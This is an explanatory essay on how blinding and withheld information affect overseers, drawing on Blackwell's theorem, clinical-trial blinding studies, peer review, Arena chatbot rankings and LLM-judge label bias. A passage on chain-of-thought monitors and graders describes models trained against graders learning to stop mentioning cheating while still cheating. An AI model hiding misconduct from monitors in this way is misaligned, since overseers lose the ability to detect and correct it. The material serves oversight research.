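# When giving the overseer more information makes an oversight mechanism weaker

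## Why an overseer might be given less information

Oversight means that one party checks another's work, as when an auditor reads a company's accounts or one AI model scores another's answers. Knowing more usually helps the checker, but some methods depend on the checker not knowing a particular fact, such as who wrote an answer or which items are tests. On Arena, a public website for comparing chatbots, a visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site shows the names immediately after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are anonymous count towards its rankings. Visitors can also pick two models by name and vote on those, but Arena keeps these votes for research.

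The visitor is an *overseer*, meaning a person, institution or AI model that judges, audits or grades another's work. The chatbots and the companies that build them are the *overseen party*. Economists call the party that sets the incentives the principal and the party that works under those incentives the agent. *Blinding* means deliberately not telling a judge a fact that could sway the verdict, as when the doctor assessing a patient in a drug trial does not know which treatment the patient received. A vote on Arena is an *anonymised comparison*, in which a judge chooses between two outputs without knowing which system made each.

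Blinding requires hiding more than names. *A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), in which language models rank one another's answers, removed telltale formatting and style where possible, gave each answer a neutral label, and reshuffled the order for every judge. It stored the key linking labels to models where no judge could access it. *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026) withheld four facts from its evaluators: the study's hypothesis, the experimental condition behind each transcript, the model's identity, and how transcripts were paired by scenario.

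Blinding can also be partial. For *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), raters scored 620 answers from ten models. The designers showed them a *reference answer*, the answer that a judge receives as the correct one, beside each answer because it was relevant to quality. They hid which model had written each answer because that was irrelevant to quality.

Removing names also leaves other clues to authorship. *Unblinding*, when the judge learns the withheld fact, can happen through planned disclosure, a leak or inference. Even without it, features associated with authorship can sway a verdict. Many evaluations now use an *LLM judge*, a large language model that scores or compares outputs. These judges tend to favour their own answers, and *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that most of this preference remained when names were hidden.

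Withholding the wrong fact can make an overseer much less accurate. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, had three LLM judges look for errors in generated text, with and without the source material it had to follow. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of sound items it leaves alone, so guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The judges' prices differed more than tenfold, but even the best judge without the source did far worse than the worst judge with it. Anyone who proposes to withhold a fact from an overseer therefore has to name the fact and explain why knowing it would make that overseer's judgments worse, since it would never do so for an ideal overseer.

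### Blackwell's theorem

The American statistician David Blackwell established this in two papers of 1951 and 1953. Suppose that a decision-maker must choose an action *a*, for instance approving or rejecting a product. The result depends on a state of the world θ that she cannot observe, such as whether the product is faulty. Write u(*a*, θ) for her payoff and E for an average weighted by probability. With no further information, she does best to pick the single action with the highest expected payoff:

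V₀ = maxₐ E[u(*a*, θ)]

If she sees a signal *s* before she chooses, she can pick the best action for each value that *s* might take:

V₁ = E[ maxₐ E[u(*a*, θ) | *s*] ]

V₁ is never smaller than V₀, because the decision-maker can always ignore *s* and earn V₀ by doing what she would have done without it. The textbook *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) uses V₁ − V₀ to measure the signal's value to her.

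Blackwell's theorem goes further and compares any two signals. Paxton (2026), in *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence*, sets out three conditions that turn out to be equivalent:

- The poorer signal is a "garbling" of the richer one: somebody who holds the richer signal could produce the poorer one by adding noise, without looking at the world again.
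- Any strategy that is possible with the poorer signal is also possible with the richer one.
- Every decision-maker who revises her beliefs by Bayes' law, the rule of probability for learning from evidence, does at least as well with the richer signal, whatever she believed beforehand and whatever she stands to lose.

Blinding is a garbling in this sense. An ideal judge never gains from having someone else remove the signature from an answer, because she could remove it herself. Many pairs of signals have no ranking because neither is a garbling of the other. Even an ideal judge can therefore be worse off when one report is replaced with a different one, though never when a report is added to those she already has.

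The theorem does not guarantee that extra information will help. An exercise in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* has two equally likely states, a payoff of 1 for naming the right one, and a signal that is right three times in four. A second, independent reading of the signal either agrees with the first, which leaves the decision unchanged, or disagrees, which returns the odds to even, so neither choice is better. The decision-maker is therefore right 75% of the time with either one reading or two.

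### A worked example

In a made-up example, each product is faulty with probability 0.3, and an inspector wants to be right as often as possible. With no test, she should approve every product, which makes her right 70% of the time.

Now she gets a test that is right 80% of the time for both faulty and sound products. When a product fails the test, the chance that it is faulty is 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 63%, so she should reject it. When a product passes, the chance that it is sound is 0.56 / (0.56 + 0.06), or about 90%, so she should approve it. If she follows the test, she is right 80% of the time.

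Next, somebody prints the maker's name on the test report. Suppose that every maker has the same fault rate, so that the name carries no information about faults. An ideal inspector ignores it and stays at 80%. A more impressionable inspector lets the name sway her in a quarter of cases, and in those cases she is right only half the time. Her accuracy is

0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.725

or 72.5%. The name has cost her 7.5 of the 10 percentage points that the test had gained. If it swayed her in more than a third of cases, she would do worse than an inspector who approved everything without looking.

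Hiding the name does not reduce accuracy here, because the name was useless. Suppose instead that half the products come from maker A, with a fault rate of 10%, and half from maker B, with a fault rate of 50%. The overall rate is still 30%. An ideal inspector who sees the names will approve everything from A, because even a product that fails the test has only about a 31% chance of being faulty. For B, she will follow the test. She is right on 90% of A's products and 80% of B's, or 85% overall. Hiding the names would now lower her accuracy by five percentage points. Whether to hide the name from a real inspector depends on how much it would help someone who used it well and how badly she is likely to use it.

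### Three assumptions behind the result

The theorem describes one decision-maker who reasons correctly about a world that does not change. Applying it to oversight requires three assumptions, each of which can fail on its own: the overseer uses the signal correctly, the overseen party does not react to it, and consulting the signal does not use it up.

The impressionable inspector violates the assumption that the overseer uses information correctly. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (Whitmeyer, 2023) gives an example in which the error is overreaction, which can be restated as an approval decision. A proposal is as likely to be good as bad. Rejecting it gains or loses nothing, approving a good one gains 20, and approving a bad one loses 30, so approval is worthwhile only if the proposal has more than a 60% chance of being good. An unfavourable report proves that the proposal is bad. A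 favourable report, correctly read, raises the chance that it is good from 50% to about 56%. A judge who reads the favourable report correctly still rejects the proposal, but one who overreacts and puts the chance at 62.5% approves it, and loses almost 2 on average each time. Without the report, she would have rejected the proposal and lost nothing.

Underreacting to a signal is less dangerous than overreacting. A judge who moves only part of the way from her starting belief towards the correct one never does worse with a signal than with none, though Whitmeyer shows that she can do worse with a richer signal than with a poorer one. His main theorem concerns judges who distort the correct belief in the same way wherever the evidence came from. Among their rules for revising beliefs, Bayes' law is the only one under which more information never hurts in any decision and always helps in some.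 Under almost any consistent departure from it, the judge would be better off knowing less in some decision. Experiments are needed to find out whether choosing between two chatbot answers is such a decision. If the judge misuses a signal, the remedies are to hide it from her, train her, or fix in advance how much weight it carries.

More information can hurt even a perfect reasoner if the overseen party reacts to it. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) illustrates this with two firms that make the same good at the same cost. If both choose their output simultaneously, they earn equal profits. If one firm sees the other's output before choosing its own, the firm that moves first produces more and the second has to cut back. In a simple version, with a price equal to 1 minus total output and no production costs, the better-informed firm's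 profit falls from 1/9 to 1/16. Its managers interpret the evidence correctly, but they lose because their rival knows they will look and they cannot credibly ignore what they see.

The same could happen to the inspector who approves everything from maker A. Once A learns of her policy, it has less reason to keep its fault rate at 10%. To prevent this, she needs to commit, in a way the makers can see, to what she will look at or how she will act on it. Better reasoning about the test would not be enough. Makers' reactions can also help the overseer, as when people work harder because somebody is watching. Economists have models of both cases.

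The theorem concerns a decision made once, so its assumption that a signal stays informative after being consulted is easy to overlook, but overseers mostly reuse the same instrument. A *hidden test set* is a collection of test questions or answers that testers keep from the people who build or tune the system. It is an independent check as long as it stays *held-out*, meaning that it plays no part in training or tuning. Developers learn a little about the questions from each published score, and if they use the scores to choose between versions of their system, the test gradually becomes part of the tuning. This can happen even if everybody reads every score correctly and nobody means to cheat. The remedy is to limit how often the test is used or to replace it.

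Arena relies on new prompts replacing old ones. Under its earlier name, LMArena, it reported that around 70% of its prompts each month were fresh and concluded that no model could plan for the questions it would face. The figure supports a weaker claim, since roughly 30% of prompts are not fresh and Arena shares some conversations with the companies whose models it ranks.

These remedies can't replace one another. A judge who overrates a famous brand will still do so when the test questions are new, and a judge who has learned to disregard brands is just as easily misled by a system that its developer has tuned to the old questions.

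### Withholding from the judge and withholding from the judged

Arena hides the models' names from voters so that their prejudices do not affect the vote, and hides the coming questions from developers so that they cannot prepare for them. A school examination often has only the second protection. The candidate does not see the questions beforehand, but the examiner knows the questions, the answers and perhaps the candidate. Information can also be withheld from an overseer to test the overseer. Airport security managers, for example, can slip the image of a weapon into a screener's queue. That image is a *seeded test item*, a case with a known answer that is mixed unmarked into an overseer's ordinary work to measure the overseer's performance.

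A single disclosure can affect both sides at once, as the written reasoning of AI models shows. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer or act. A *monitor* is a person or model that reads outputs, reasoning or internal states to detect misbehaviour, but doesn't set the model's reward in training. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) treats *monitorability* as a monitor's ability to predict properties of a model's behaviour, and here the term refers to prediction from the chain of thought. In almost every setting OpenAI tried, monitors that read the chain of thought did substantially better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs.

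A *grader* may read the same text, but its score becomes part of the training reward. Training strengthens whatever the model did before a high score, so if the grader marks down reasoning that mentions cheating, the model may stop mentioning it and go on cheating. Earlier work by OpenAI found that strong direct supervision of the chain of thought can have this effect. Training produces this change without the model planning it or needing to know that anybody is reading.

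A monitor thus differs from a grader in where its verdict goes, and developers can lose track of this. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed in *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* that graders had accidentally received chains of thought during the training of several released models. The company found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out harder-to-measure effects. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, mostly agreed in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, but warned that the tests could have missed a model learning to leave out rare but alarming thoughts.

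Withholding the chain of thought from a grader therefore stops persuasive reasoning from swaying the grader's verdict on the answer, and it avoids directly pressuring the model to make its reasoning look good. But the grader may then miss misconduct that only the reasoning reveals. Developers face the same choice with an *interpretability tool*, a method that reads information from a model's internal computations. One common kind is a *probe*, a small classifier trained on those computations to detect a single property, such as toxicity. Developers can give a probe's reading to an auditor, who uses it to judge the finished model, or they can feed it into the reward, where it also shapes the model that the auditor will later judge.

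## Blinding in human evaluation and what happens when it is removed

Most measurements of how blinding affects human judges come from medicine. In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients at random to either the treatment under study or a comparison treatment or placebo (an inactive imitation). An *outcome assessor*, who is the overseer here, later judges how each patient has fared.

### How a blinded trial works

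A trial starts with a random list that assigns a treatment to each successive patient. A party that will neither treat nor assess the patients, often a pharmacist or a central office, keeps the list and the code that links patient numbers to treatments. A doctor receives a numbered package only after committing to enroll a patient. In a drug trial, the packages look alike. The assessor examines the patient and records a rating against the number. Except in a medical emergency, nobody uses the code to look up a treatment until the ratings are final.

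Allocation concealment and blinding are different safeguards in clinical trials. *Allocation concealment* means hiding the next assignment from whoever enrols patients. A doctor who knows that the next place is for the new treatment could save it for a healthier patient, and some researchers have held sealed envelopes up to the light to see the assignment. Blinding begins after a patient has joined the trial, and it keeps people's expectations from affecting her care and assessment. A trial that compares surgery with tablets can always conceal the next assignment, but it cannot blind the surgeon.

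Trials can blind patients, staff and assessors separately. If a nurse gives patients extra care because she knows they are on the new drug, the extra care changes their health. Researchers call this performance bias. If an assessor reads an ambiguous wound as healed because he knows the patient had the new drug, only the record changes. Researchers call this detection bias. The term "double-blind" does not specify which of these groups were blinded.

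Blinding an assessor is harder when the treatment is a talking therapy, because patients know which treatment they received and may mention it. O'Keeffe (2026), in *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions*, reviewed 52 recent trials from leading psychiatry journals. Assessors were blind in 44 of them, but only 27 of those reports explained how the team kept them blind. The most common method was to ask patients not to reveal their treatment, with reminders at each visit. Some teams put assessors and therapists in different buildings, and one had assessors leave meetings before colleagues discussed treatment.

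An assessor can become unblinded without anyone naming the treatment, for instance when a patient uses a phrase she learned in therapy. Several of the teams had assessors log such incidents and hand over to a colleague who was still blind. Two trials also recorded their interviews so that a new assessor could rate a version with the clues edited out.

If a drug causes a dry mouth or drowsiness and the placebo does not, patients can often work out which they are taking. Some trials therefore use an *active placebo*, which contains an ingredient that imitates the side effects. *Impact of active placebo controls on estimated drug effects in randomized trials* (Laursen, Broager and colleagues, 2025) examined meta-analyses (pooled results of similar trials) that included both kinds of placebo. Its main analysis covered 727 trials. If side effects often unblinded people and so inflated the results,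 drugs should have looked better against ordinary placebos. On average they looked only 2% better, but the estimate was compatible with anything from a 23% exaggeration to a 24% underestimate. The effect also varied widely between meta-analyses, for reasons the researchers could not identify.

Researchers sometimes test a blind by asking assessors to guess which treatment each patient received. O'Keeffe points out that correct guesses don't prove the blind failed. An assessor who guesses "treatment" for every patient who improved will beat chance whenever the treatment works, even if she has learned nothing about who received it. Patients' guesses have the same problem. In *Successful Blinding or Wishful Thinking*, Gevers‐Montoro, Muñoz Laguna and colleagues found markedly larger treatment effects among unblinded participants in a trial of spinal manipulation. But some patients in the placebo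 group may have believed they had the real treatment because they already felt better.

### Blinded and non-blinded assessors in the same trial

The cleanest way to measure detection bias is to have a blinded and a non-blinded assessor judge the same patients. In *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012) searched for trials that used both kinds of assessor for a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a wound had healed. They obtained usable results from 21 trials with 4,391 patients.

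They compared the verdicts through odds ratios. The odds of failure in a group are the number of patients who failed divided by the number who did not. Dividing the treated group's odds by the control group's gives the odds ratio, and a figure below 1 favours the treatment. The researchers then divided the non-blinded assessors' odds ratio by the blinded assessors':

ratio of odds ratios = OR(non-blinded) / OR(blinded)

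A result below 1 means the treatment looked better to the assessors who knew who had received it. The pooled result was 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96), so non-blinded assessors exaggerated the odds ratio by 36% on average.

Non-blinded assessors saw the new treatment more favourably than blinded assessors did in 15 of the 21 trials, and the ratio in single trials ranged from 0.02 to 14.4. Some of that range is noise from small trials. Some may come from conscientious assessors who feared favouring the new treatment and overcorrected. Across all the trials, non-blinded assessors were more lenient with both groups, recording 35% fewer failures than blinded assessors among treated patients and 18% fewer among controls.

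In the trials with data on agreement, the two kinds of assessor typically gave the same verdict on 78% of patients. Changing the verdicts on 3% of patients in a typical trial would have removed the bias in the estimated effect.

A made-up trial with 50 patients in each group shows how so few verdicts can change the estimated effect. The blinded assessor records 20 failures among treated patients and 25 among controls, so the odds ratio is (20/30) / (25/25), or 0.67. The non-blinded assessor agrees about all the controls but counts three of the treated failures as successes, so her odds ratio is (17/33) / (25/25), or 0.52. The two assessors agree on 97 patients out of 100, yet the ratio of their odds ratios is 0.77, an exaggeration of 23%. High agreement between an informed overseer and a blind one is therefore poor evidence that the information is harmless, because a few disagreements that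 all favour one side don't cancel out the way scattered ones tend to.

Hróbjartsson's group repeated the analysis for other kinds of outcome, and *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (Page, Higgins and colleagues, 2016) collected the results. On rating scales, such as scores for the severity of an illness, non-blinded assessors exaggerated the benefit by 0.23 standard deviations. For the time until an event, the equivalent of the ratio of odds ratios was 0.73. Neither interval included the value for no bias.

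Most of these outcomes required judgment, whereas an assessor's hopes are unlikely to affect a count of deaths. Within the 21 trials, the ratio was 0.55 for clearly subjective outcomes and 0.93 for moderately subjective ones. This fits the expected pattern, but there were too few trials to confirm it statistically.

### The MetaBLIND study

Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020), a larger team that included Hróbjartsson, were surprised by the result of their MetaBLIND study, *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*. The study covered 142 meta-analyses containing 1,153 trials in total. Each meta-analysis included some trials that blinded a given group of people and some that did not. The researchers compared the two kinds of trial within each meta-analysis and averaged the differences. As before, a ratio below 1 means that treatments looked better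 without blinding.

| People blinded in some trials but not others | Outcome | Meta-analyses (trials) | Ratio of odds ratios (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | Reported by the patients | 18 (132) | 0.91 (0.61 to 1.34) |
| Patients | Reported by blinded observers | 14 (95) | 0.98 (0.69 to 1.39) |
| Healthcare staff | Decisions by staff, such as readmission | 29 (173) | 1.01 (0.84 to 1.19) |
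| Healthcare staff | Reported by blinded observers or patients | 13 (91) | 0.97 (0.64 to 1.45) |
| Outcome assessors | Subjective judgments by the assessors | 46 (397) | 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18) |

None of the averages differs clearly from 1, and the ratio did not fall as outcomes became more subjective. For the most subjective outcomes it was 1.10, on the opposite side of 1 from the prediction, though the interval was wide.

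MetaBLIND's results probably differ from those of the earlier reviews because the studies were designed differently. Hróbjartsson's reviews compared two verdicts on the same patients, whereas MetaBLIND compared different trials, which may differ in much besides blinding. Another possible explanation is that blinding matters for subjective outcomes, and studies that mix in objective ones dilute the effect. That may explain some older null results, but it cannot explain MetaBLIND's, because its comparison of assessors used only subjective outcomes.

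Some of those differences would make blinding look more important than it is. In MetaBLIND's data, trials with blinded assessors were also more likely to have concealed the allocation properly, so they were probably better run. Other differences could hide a real bias. Trials that admit a wide range of patients and do little to ensure they take their medicine tend to find smaller benefits, and they may also be less likely to use blinding. The smaller benefits would then offset the optimism of unblinded assessors. Some "blinded" trials will have lost their blinding along the way, and the researchers will have misclassified others. Both problems push the ratio towards 1. The method also leaves out any field in which every trial is blinded because researchers consider blinding essential.

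The comparison for patients' own reports is particularly weak. Of its 132 trials, 68 tested how well people recalled information, which has little to do with how a patient feels after treatment. In 17 of the 18 meta-analyses, either the blinded or the non-blinded side had at most two trials.

The within-trial reviews may instead overstate the usual bias. Trials with two sets of assessors are rare, and 15 of the 21 concerned surgery or another procedure. In every trial, the two assessments also differed in other ways, such as their timing or the kind of staff who made them. An average exaggeration of about 10% would fit both headline results, since the interval around 0.64 runs up to 0.96 and the interval around MetaBLIND's 1.01 runs down to 0.86.

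Later reviews have mostly supported blinding but differ on the size of the effect. *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) pooled 47 studies. For assessors judging yes-or-no outcomes, the ratio was 0.86 in within-trial comparisons and 0.82 in between-trial comparisons. So between-trial studies sometimes detect the effect, although nearly all the studies in the review had a high risk of bias, largely because they did not separate the effect of blinding from the effects of other trial features.

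Wang, Parpia and colleagues (2024) surveyed 41 meta-epidemiological studies in *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies demonstrates overestimation of effects in randomized trials*. They found with high certainty that non-blinded assessors exaggerate effects on subjective outcomes, with a ratio of 0.69. They found a much larger bias, with moderate certainty, when patients reported on themselves (ratio 0.36). They considered the effect uncertain for most other combinations of person and outcome. Poor allocation concealment had a ratio of 0.92, so on these estimates it biases results less than a non-blinded assessor of a subjective outcome does.

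In cancer research, knowing the treatment seems to matter little. Many cancer trials are open-label, meaning that everybody at the hospital knows who is taking which drug, so regulators recommend that central reviewers who do not know also examine the scans. *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* (Funada, Luo and colleagues, 2023) compared the two sets of verdicts. Local doctors exaggerated by about 5% how much the drugs delayed the worsening of a cancer, and did not exaggerate the share of patients whose tumours shrank. Doctors judge tumours by published measurement criteria, which hope may influence less than it influences a general impression of recovery. However, only 63% of the reports confirmed that the central reviewers were blind, and many trials that used both sets of reviewers published only one set of results.

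Moustgaard and colleagues advised trial designers to keep blinding where they can until somebody replicates their study. That advice seems right for assessors who have to use judgment, because the within-trial evidence is more direct and knowing the treatment would do little to help an assessor decide whether a wound has healed.

### Authors' names in peer review

An author's name may tell a peer reviewer something about the work. In single-blind review, the reviewers of a scientific paper know who wrote it, but the authors do not know who the reviewers are. In double-blind review, neither side knows who the other is.

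In *Nobel and Novice*, Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) tested how an author's name affects peer review. They invited more than 3,300 researchers to review a finance manuscript by a Nobel laureate and a little-known research associate, showing only the laureate's name, only the associate's name, or no name. Of the reviewers, 23% recommended rejection when they saw the laureate's name, 48% when they saw no name, and 65% when they saw the associate's name.

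All the referees read the same paper, so its quality cannot explain the gap of 42 percentage points. The blinded referees were not necessarily the most accurate, because a laureate's record is some evidence that a paper is sound, and an ideal referee would take it into account. But a referee has the whole paper in front of her, so the name should add little to what she can check. The experiment used only one paper, whose true merit nobody knows, so it measures how much names change referees' judgments but not how often they mislead referees.

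*Reviewer bias in single- versus double-blind peer review* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) covered a whole computer science conference. Each submission went to four referees, two who could see the authors' names and two who could not. The odds of recommending a paper by a famous author were 1.63 times as high for referees who saw the names as for those who did not. The ratio was 1.58 for papers from top universities and 2.10 for papers from top companies. Names also influenced which papers referees volunteered to read. *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review* (Stelmakh, Shah and Singh, 2019) later showed that the type of statistical test used to produce these figures can find bias where there is none. That criticism applies less to the Nobel experiment because it assigned names at random to one fixed text.

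In November 2025, a software fault in OpenReview, a website that many AI conferences use to manage peer review, exposed the names of anonymous authors, referees and area chairs (the senior researchers who oversee the referees). The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) was in its discussion period at the time, when authors answer criticisms and referees may revise their scores. The organisers restored the reviews and scores from before the discussion, assigned papers to new area chairs, and threatened to reject the submissions of anyone who exploited the leak.

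Restoring the old scores removed changes that the leak might have caused, but it also removed changes that referees had made for good reasons after reading the authors' replies. After the leak, an author's reputation could sway referees, and authors could find the people judging them and press them for better scores. New area chairs and the threat of rejection dealt mainly with pressure from authors, because neither could undo a referee's knowledge of who had written a paper.

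### Orchestra auditions and anonymous CVs

The best-known example of blinding outside science is the screen that hides musicians from the jury at orchestra auditions. In *Orchestrating Impartiality*, Goldin and Rouse (2000) studied audition records from American orchestras, many of which had adopted screens over the previous decades. They estimated that a screen raised a woman's chance of advancing from certain preliminary rounds by 50% and increased her chance of winning the final round severalfold.

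The evidence that screens helped women in auditions is weaker than its fame suggests. In the simple averages, women often did worse behind a screen than in open auditions. Goldin and Rouse argued that screens had encouraged more women to apply, including weaker players, so the averages compared different groups. They therefore looked at musicians who had auditioned both with and without a screen, which is a sensible correction but leaves few people to compare. In 2019 the data scientist Jonatan Pallesen and the statistician Andrew Gelman both argued that the resulting estimates were too noisy to support the popular claims. Goldin and Rouse had acknowledged large standard errors and one persistent result in the opposite direction, for semi-final rounds. The study is compatible with a large benefit to women, a small one, or none.

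A French experiment with job applications produced a clearer result, in which blinding hurt the people it was supposed to protect. In Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon (2015), *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés*, each participating firm was randomly assigned to receive either ordinary CVs or CVs without names and other identifying details from the public employment service. With ordinary CVs, about one in ten candidates from immigrant families or deprived neighbourhoods got an interview, compared with one in eight of the other candidates. With anonymous CVs, the rate for the first group fell to about one in 22, while the rate for the others rose to one in six.

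According to the researchers, recruiters had been using identity to interpret the rest of the CV. A recruiter who knows that a candidate has faced more obstacles can make allowances for a gap in employment or a thin record. Anonymous CVs hid the candidate's background but still showed the gap. Identity changed what the other facts on the CV meant, whereas in the trials that Hróbjartsson reviewed, the treatment's name had no bearing on whether a particular wound had healed.

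The firms had also chosen to take part. Those that joined tended to treat minority candidates comparatively well when they could see the candidates' identities, and employers who discriminated had good reason to decline. The experiment therefore measured how anonymity affects well-disposed recruiters, and it could have the opposite effect on hostile ones.

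## Telling a judge which model wrote an answer

A chatbot's name could sway a visitor to Arena, much as a laureate's name swayed referees, so the site hides it until she has voted. The announcement of the site's first version, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), already described this procedure. The visitor can ask several questions before voting, and the site picks two new models at random for the next comparison.

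Arena turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons that gives each chatbot a rating R. On the scale that chess players use, the chance that chatbot A beats chatbot B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Two chatbots with equal ratings each win half their contests, and one with a 100-point lead wins 64%. The ratings are the numbers that best fit all the votes so far, so each new vote shifts them slightly.

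If voters could see the names, even mild prejudice would distort these ratings. Suppose two chatbots are equally good, but one voter in ten always picks the better-known chatbot. That chatbot will win 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 55% of the votes, which the formula converts into a lead of 35 points. Collecting more votes would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't remove the bias.

Visible names would also make the ranking partly circular. People learn which chatbots are good from rankings like Arena's, so voters who knew the names would partly repeat the old ranking in their votes. Somebody choosing a chatbot may reasonably rely on its reputation, but she can learn something new from a ranking only if the votes are based on the answers.

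### How labels affect LLM judges

Researchers can study the effect of a name more closely in LLM judges than in people, because a model can score the same text hundreds of times in separate conversations, with no memory of the name it saw before.

*Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025) used real model names. ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote a blog post for ten titles, and all three judged the 30 posts. The judges saw no names, the true names, or one of two sets of swapped names. Gemini chose its own post as the best 45% of the time without names, 11% when that post carried Gemini's name, and 51% when it carried Claude's. Claude chose its own post 47% of the time without names, 60% under its own name, and 18% under Gemini's.

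The labels changed the share of votes by up to 50 percentage points, but changed ratings for coherence, informativeness and conciseness by at most 12. Asking judges for specific ratings may therefore limit the damage from labels. Saraf and colleagues also concluded that judges favoured posts they believed to be their own. But Gemini marked down posts under its own name and preferred those under Claude's. The brands' reputations explain the pattern better, although three judges and 30 posts are a small sample.

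Labelling answers with real model names mixes the effect of a judge's opinion of a brand with that of any favouritism towards itself. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) separated the two by leaving out the brands. It also removed writing style as a clue, since style might reveal the author whatever the label said.

Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, received a pool of 200 ready-made sentences, each describing an event, character, setting or style for a story. Each model had to select the 20 that would be most useful for a single story and did this 30 times, which produced 300 selections in total. Nobody wrote any stories, so the selections differed only in which sentences they contained.

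The same ten models then acted as judges. They scored selections from 1 to 7 for originality, coherence, "dimensionality" (how much the parts depend on one another for meaning) and "tellability" (whether there is a story worth telling). In the blind experiment, every judge scored all 300 selections three times without labels.

For the labelled experiment, the researchers used the blind scores to make 40 pairs for each judge. A pair contained one of the judge's own selections and one by another model that the judge had scored almost equally. The judge then scored each selection separately, both with a prompt that called it "your own selection" and with a prompt that attributed it to "another language model". Each label was therefore true in half the cases and false in the other half. The average scores were:

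| Who made the selection | Label: "your own selection" | Label: "another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 (true label) | 4.50 (false label) |
| Another model | 4.91 (false label) | 4.48 (true label) |

The "own" label raised the average score by 0.43 points compared with the "other" label, and a false label had as much effect as a true one. The difference was 0.29 for coherence, 0.32 for tellability, 0.53 for originality and 0.57 for dimensionality. The rows of the table barely differ because the researchers matched the pairs to produce that result, so this similarity is not evidence about self-preference.

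All ten judges gave higher scores to work labelled as their own than to work labelled as another model's. Compared with their blind scores, six raised their scores under the "own" label and lowered them under the "other" label. Only the increase was clear for Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and only the decrease was clear for GPT-5.5. Llama 4 Maverick lowered its scores under both labels, but more under the "other" label.

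Chae and colleagues repeated the labelled experiment with 90 research proposals, which a separate model had rewritten in a uniform style. On a ten-point scale, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 and novelty scores by 0.24 but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12. The label's effect therefore depends on which quality the judge is scoring.

### Label effects that vary by document

The effect of a label also depends on the text it is attached to. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) took four documents he had written and gave each one six filenames. One filename was neutral, two mentioned a person (Sergey or Chen), and three mentioned a model (ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini). GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon rated the writing from 0 to 10. Each judge scored every combination of document and filename 152 times, for a total of 10,944 scores.

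The average effects were small. Compared with neutral or human names, the names of AI models lowered GPT's scores by 0.09 and Gemini's by 0.20, and raised Claude's by 0.12. The effects on single documents were often much larger. The table gives the number of points by which a judge scored a document higher when the filename mentioned the judge's own model family than when it mentioned a rival:

| Document | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon |
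|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching assignment | +0.03 | −0.09 | +0.07 |
| Book extract | −0.14 | −0.56 | +0.04 |
| Article on junior chess | −0.02 | −0.49 | +0.03 |
| Exam answer | −0.01 | +0.75 | +0.05 |
| Average | −0.04 | −0.10 | +0.05 |

Claude's average of −0.10 combines a large bonus for one document with large penalties for two others. These differences matter because every score fell between 2.5 and 6.8, which is only part of the scale. Claude gave one of three marks in 76% of its replies, so changing the label mostly changed how often it chose one of those marks over another.

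Popov also found signs that a filename's effect depends on how the judge receives it. In the main experiment, the filename was part of the prompt, and a Claude label raised the score Claude gave the exam answer from 3.56 to 4.25. When he ran the same test through Claude's own software, the label made almost no difference. When he uploaded the document as a file, the label lowered the score from 4.77 to 4.49. This was an exploratory check on one document and one judge, but it suggests a label effect measured in one system may not carry over to another.

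Hiding the filename removes the label's effect on every document without anybody having to estimate it. Popov's results suggest that leaving the names visible and subtracting a judge's average bias in scoring its own work would be a poor remedy. For Claude, this correction would add 0.10 points to every document labelled as Claude's, which would raise the exam answer's already excessive score and correct only a fraction of the penalty for the book extract.

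### Self-preference when names are hidden

A judge may still show *self-preference* when the label is hidden, meaning that it scores its own outputs above equally good outputs by other models. Self-preference is hard to measure because a strong model's outputs may actually be better. If a model picks its own answers 70% of the time, and neutral judges would pick that model's answers just as often, its choices are not evidence of bias.

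A model that answers a hard question wrongly will probably miss the mistake when it judges that answer, but it might miss the same mistake in any other model's answer. An experiment that counts only how often a model accepts its own wrong answers will therefore count incompetence as favouritism. According to Chae and colleagues, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) attributed about 90% of measured self-preference to judges' uncertainty about which answer was better. If that is right, most of the self-preference reported in the literature is an artefact of measurement.

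The blind experiment by Chae and colleagues gives this view some support. Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average scores than other models' selections. The gap was largest for Kimi K2.6, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also ranked Kimi's selections among the best. Grok 4.3 scored its own selections 0.67 points lower than other models' selections.

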